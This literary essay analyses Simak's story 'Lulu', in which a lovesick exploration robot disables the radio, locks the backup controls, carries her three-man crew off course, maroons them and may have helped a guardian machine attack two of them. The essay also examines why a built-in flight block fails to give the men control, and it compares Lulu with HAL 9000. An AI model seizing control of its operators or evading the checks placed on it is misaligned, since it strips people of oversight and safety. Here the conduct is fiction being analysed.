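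Lulu is a planetary exploration robot that serves as a ship, base, laboratory and transmitter. Her makers spent twenty years and ten billion dollars on her. Her sensors collect more information in an hour than a large party of human explorers could in a month. She would do the job better alone, but regulations require at least three people aboard any robot of her class. Jimmy Robins works the radio, Ben Parris repairs robots, and the narrator interprets what she finds. None of them has much to do. Lulu cooks and does the laundry, and she cured Ben's cold overnight. She also talks constantly, reads over the men's shoulders and gives them bad advice at poker.

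### Novels, verse and a planet called Honeymoon

Lulu has been silent for an unusually long time, and the men have enjoyed it without asking what she is doing. One evening she tells them in a shaky voice that she loves them. The narrator, half listening, asks which one. She says she loves all three and is going to elope with them. He yawns and remarks that at least nobody will be jealous. Ben goes to check and comes back sweating. They are off course, and Lulu has disabled the radio and locked the compartment that holds the backup controls.

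They then argue about whose fault it is. The narrator blames Jimmy, who writes terrible love poetry and can't be stopped. Ben blames the last planet they surveyed, which they nicknamed Honeymoon. The narrator refuses to describe what its inhabitants do, except to say that he wrote his report goggle-eyed and blushing and that headquarters has probably locked it away. Ben is also angry at whoever chose the sentimental novels that somebody read to Lulu on Earth.

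Lulu defends the novels by saying that she needs all kinds of information about people's inner lives to do her work well. Jimmy later agrees that she couldn't have done her job if her builders hadn't made her so human. Her love therefore comes from a sensible design decision. Although nobody told her to love anyone, she was meant to understand people, and much of what she was given to learn from was romance.

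The narrator recognizes half of Lulu's endearments from Jimmy's poems and the other half from the novels. She does more than recite them, because she also acts on what she says. She gives up the mission she was made for, and the narrator expects headquarters to scrap her if she ever returns. The novels probably supplied her plan as well as her vocabulary, since lovers in such books run away together.

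Lulu refuses to go home because she expects the men to leave her when they get there, and she won't take the risk. The narrator warns her that people will come looking for them. She agrees, and says that this is why they have to go so far. He then argues that the three men will die of old age in about fifty years, however well she cares for them. Ben pictures her as a weeping widow without even a child to comfort her. Lulu replies that she has thought of this and will not let them die.

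This is the most alarming thing Lulu says, but nobody asks her how, and Simak quickly moves on to a joke. She turns out the lights and sings the men a lullaby so loudly that they can't sleep, until Ben throws a shoe at her speaker.

### How to annoy a robot

The men can't discuss an escape, because Lulu hears every word. Jimmy solves this by writing a poem. A page of it, in which the poet calls himself dirty, lazy and unworthy of her eternal love, falls on the narrator's knee. The narrator crumples the page and throws it at Ben, who throws it back several times before he understands he is supposed to read it.

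The men stop washing and shaving, leave plates on the table and knock out their pipes on the floor. Lulu nags and pleads for a couple of weeks, then announces in a suffering voice that a love like hers can put up with poor hygiene. The men are privately sick of the mess, and they clean up. She takes this as a tribute to her self-sacrifice and becomes more affectionate than ever. Ben tries to explain the physical side of love to her, but she is hurt and answers with Jimmy's verses about how pure and lofty love is.

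The narrator then goes through the things that men do to put women off:

- Gambling and drink won't work, because he thinks women object to those out of fear for their own security, and Lulu doesn't depend on the crew for anything. There is no drink aboard anyway.
- Staying out all night is impossible on a spaceship.
- There is no other woman.

So he drops the comparison, asks what a *machine* would hate, and decides on uselessness. He sits on the floor against the wall and does nothing. He won't even smoke, since smoking is an activity. Ben joins him, and later Jimmy does too. Lulu examines them, finds them healthy and is furious. She begs, flatters, insults them and threatens to throw them off the ship. After about five days, she stops speaking to them.

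This works much better than the dirt did, perhaps because it is the first thing they have tried that takes account of what she is. But the narrator still thinks of her as a woman. In the long silence he imagines that she has the brain of a disappointed old maid, with a cat, a canary and a furnished room, and he feels sorry for her. He also convinces himself that she has given up and is taking them home but, like a woman, is too proud to admit it. So he isn't surprised when she lands, opens the door and lets in the smell of Earth. All three men run for the woods before she can change her mind.

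The trees are wrong, and so are the stars.

### The rules that hold

Outside, the men find a neat pyramid of supplies and a notice telling them, with a curse, to get to work. Lulu has packed food, clothes, a tent, medicine and weapons, with written advice on most of the boxes. She has nailed the tool chest shut as hard as she can so they will have to struggle to open it. She has even included paper and a box of pencils for Jimmy.

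Jimmy protests that robots aren't supposed to do this sort of thing. Ben, who knows robots, says that they aren't allowed to harm people, and that Lulu hasn't harmed or abandoned anybody, because the men ran away from her. The narrator calls this a shyster's argument, and Ben replies that Lulu can make such arguments because her makers must have filled her with law along with everything else. Ben also adds up the time she must have spent making the supplies and finding a planet where people could live. The narrator points out that the planet also had to look and smell like Earth, because she couldn't force the men out and needed them to rush out by themselves.

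Because of the rule against harm, the men have a tent and three guns instead of being in a vacuum. Lulu also learned from the rule that the men had to take the last step themselves.

She then discovers a second rule. As the men run back, shouting for her to wait, she shoots up about a thousand feet, hangs there, sinks, rises again and finally bangs down on the ground. Ben decides that her conscience won't let her leave while she can see them, and from then on one of them always stays near her. The real reason, which she tells the narrator much later, is that her builders put in a block that stops her flying without at least one human aboard. She calls the block, which the crew had never heard of, a dirty human trick.

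Ewald's short plot summary, *Lulu*, mentions the block only in brackets, but the block deserves more attention because it works perfectly and still doesn't give the men control. Presumably the builders wanted to prevent ten billion dollars' worth of equipment from wandering off alone. The block didn't prevent the elopement because all three men were aboard, and it doesn't restrict where the ship goes. It even gives a runaway ship a reason to hold on to a person, since she can't fly without one. On the beach, the block does keep Lulu from marooning the men outright, but it can't make her open her door, and they can't leave without her.

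### Elmer

The next morning something the size of a rhinoceros charges the camp. It looks like a beetle, has a metal hide and runs on wheels. Ben shoots at it without much effect and runs for the ship. When he falls, Lulu reaches out a long tentacle, picks the thing up, whirls it round and throws it into the sea. When Ben thanks her, she tells him to get out of her sight.

The men call the creature Elmer. They can't decide whether it is an animal or a machine, and settle on some of each. Elmer guards a ruined city whose builders died out perhaps a thousand years ago, and has patrolled it for so long that its wheels have worn tracks in the ground. The city would give humans their first look at an advanced civilization, if the men could get in.

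For ten days they watch Elmer from a hilltop. At night Elmer comes down to the camp, and in the morning they find wheel marks beside Lulu. They assume it hides behind her to spy on them. One day it attacks Ben and the narrator while they are cutting timber and chases them up trees. Jimmy hears the shots and runs to help, which leaves Lulu unwatched. By the time they all get back, somebody has swept the ground around her, and Elmer has disappeared.

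That night the narrator knocks on Lulu's side and asks whether she is with Elmer. She finds the question vulgar. She says Elmer is a scholar and a gentleman, and touchingly loyal to masters who died long ago. Elmer only wanted the phosphate in the men's bones, because the local animals have run out and birds are hard to catch. When the narrator is horrified, she answers that if Elmer had contained a metal that humans wanted, "you'd break him up without a second thought". The typewriter in "Skirmish" wouldn't say whether it was Crane's friend or his enemy, but Lulu is open about being a machine and about Elmer being closer to her than the men are.

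The story supports much of what Lulu says about people. The next day, with the guard gone, Ben and Jimmy walk into the caves above the city and come back with their pockets full of beautiful objects. They don't know what the objects are for, and the narrator compares the two men to magpies. Ben then insists that Earth has to know about the find. When the narrator asks whether this means breaking Lulu open, Ben says yes, although she has cooked his meals and saved his life, and he hopes that the caves contain explosives. The narrator objects only that it wouldn't work, because she would mend the hole and hit them with a club.

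The narrator suspects that Lulu met Elmer in secret because she was ashamed of Elmer, having picked up human snobbery as part of her education. Then it occurs to him that he may be the snob, and that he may have invented her shame to avoid admitting that human qualities aren't the only ones worth having. Simak didn't need that paragraph for the plot, and it is the best evidence that he took Lulu's side seriously.

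As a defence of Elmer, though, her reply is poor. That people would do the same to him doesn't make it all right for him to dissolve them, and he has already emptied the neighbourhood of animals. Her own conduct is doubtful too. The narrator is sure that the two of them planned the attack in the woods to draw Jimmy away, so that she could take Elmer inside. If he is right, she let her lover hunt two of the men whom she wasn't allowed to hurt. (Ewald has the pair conspiring to keep the crew away from the ruins, but their plan actually left the ruins unguarded.)

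### "The Death of Lulu"

The men count on Lulu getting lonely. Once Elmer has moved in, she is content to stay where she is, and they have nothing left to bargain with. The narrator starts planning for a life on the beach.

All this time Jimmy has been using up his paper on what he calls a saga, "The Death of Lulu", about a good machine with a soul as pure as crystal. He read it aloud every night after supper until the narrator threatened to take his third of the food and camp elsewhere. Ben then switched to the narrator's side, and the two of them voted to ban the recitals. While the others are thinking about explosives, Jimmy stays behind to finish the saga.

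In Ewald's account of the ending, Jimmy reads the saga to Lulu, who is "a sucker for everything he writes". She throws Elmer out, takes the men back and leaves to wander among the stars. The others warn Jimmy that he had better write about the "comforts and glory of home".

The poems that helped cause the trouble are now the crew's only means of steering the ship. Orders, arguments, dirt, idleness and gunfire have all failed to get them back to Earth. The men still don't control Lulu, but they can influence her through one bad poet, who must keep her interested and change her mind without her noticing. This may have worked, because the narrator mentions near the beginning that headquarters found out what had happened, so somebody must have got word home. Since then, headquarters has given such robots numbers and treated naming one as a crime. That is a strange response, since the novels and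 the locked controls did at least as much damage as the name.

### Comedy, radio and HAL

Without the jokes, "Lulu" is about three people shut inside a machine that controls their air and food, listens to everything they say, cuts them off from Earth and promises that they won't be allowed to die. Readers seldom take it that way, mostly because Simak writes Lulu as a 1950s caricature of a woman in love. She nags about the dishes, sulks and falls for poetry, and after one romance goes badly, she starts another with somebody unsuitable. Open Road Media's *Epilog* describes her as taking on a female identity, but the crew had a large part in it, since they named her and the narrator gave her the canary.

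The caricature is dated and often tiresome. It makes Lulu's captives look like henpecked husbands, and it lets Simak drop the question of what she meant by not letting them die. It also works against the men, since the narrator walks into her trap because he is so sure he knows how a woman behaves after losing an argument. It is hard to judge how far Simak intended this as a joke against the narrator, because Lulu really does sulk.

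*X Minus One* broadcast a version of "Lulu" lasting just under twenty-two minutes on October 31, 1957, a few months after the story appeared in a magazine. Tangent Online finds it funny throughout and credits much of the humor to Simak's treatment of Lulu as an "analog of a human female in love". It also compares her to HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), but adds that "HAL 9000 Lulu ain't". Both have minds of their own, and both keep out someone who badly wants to come in.

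Lulu has little else in common with HAL. HAL kills most of his crew and tells the survivor that the mission is too important to let a human endanger it. Lulu abandons her mission for the sake of her crew, and even when she is angriest with them, she packs them a medicine chest. HAL is far more dangerous, but the surviving astronaut gets back in through an emergency airlock and disconnects him. The narrator of "Lulu" limps around his ship looking for a way in and finds the hatch shut tight. He doubts that he could take over the controls even if he got inside, and he would have to fight Elmer first.
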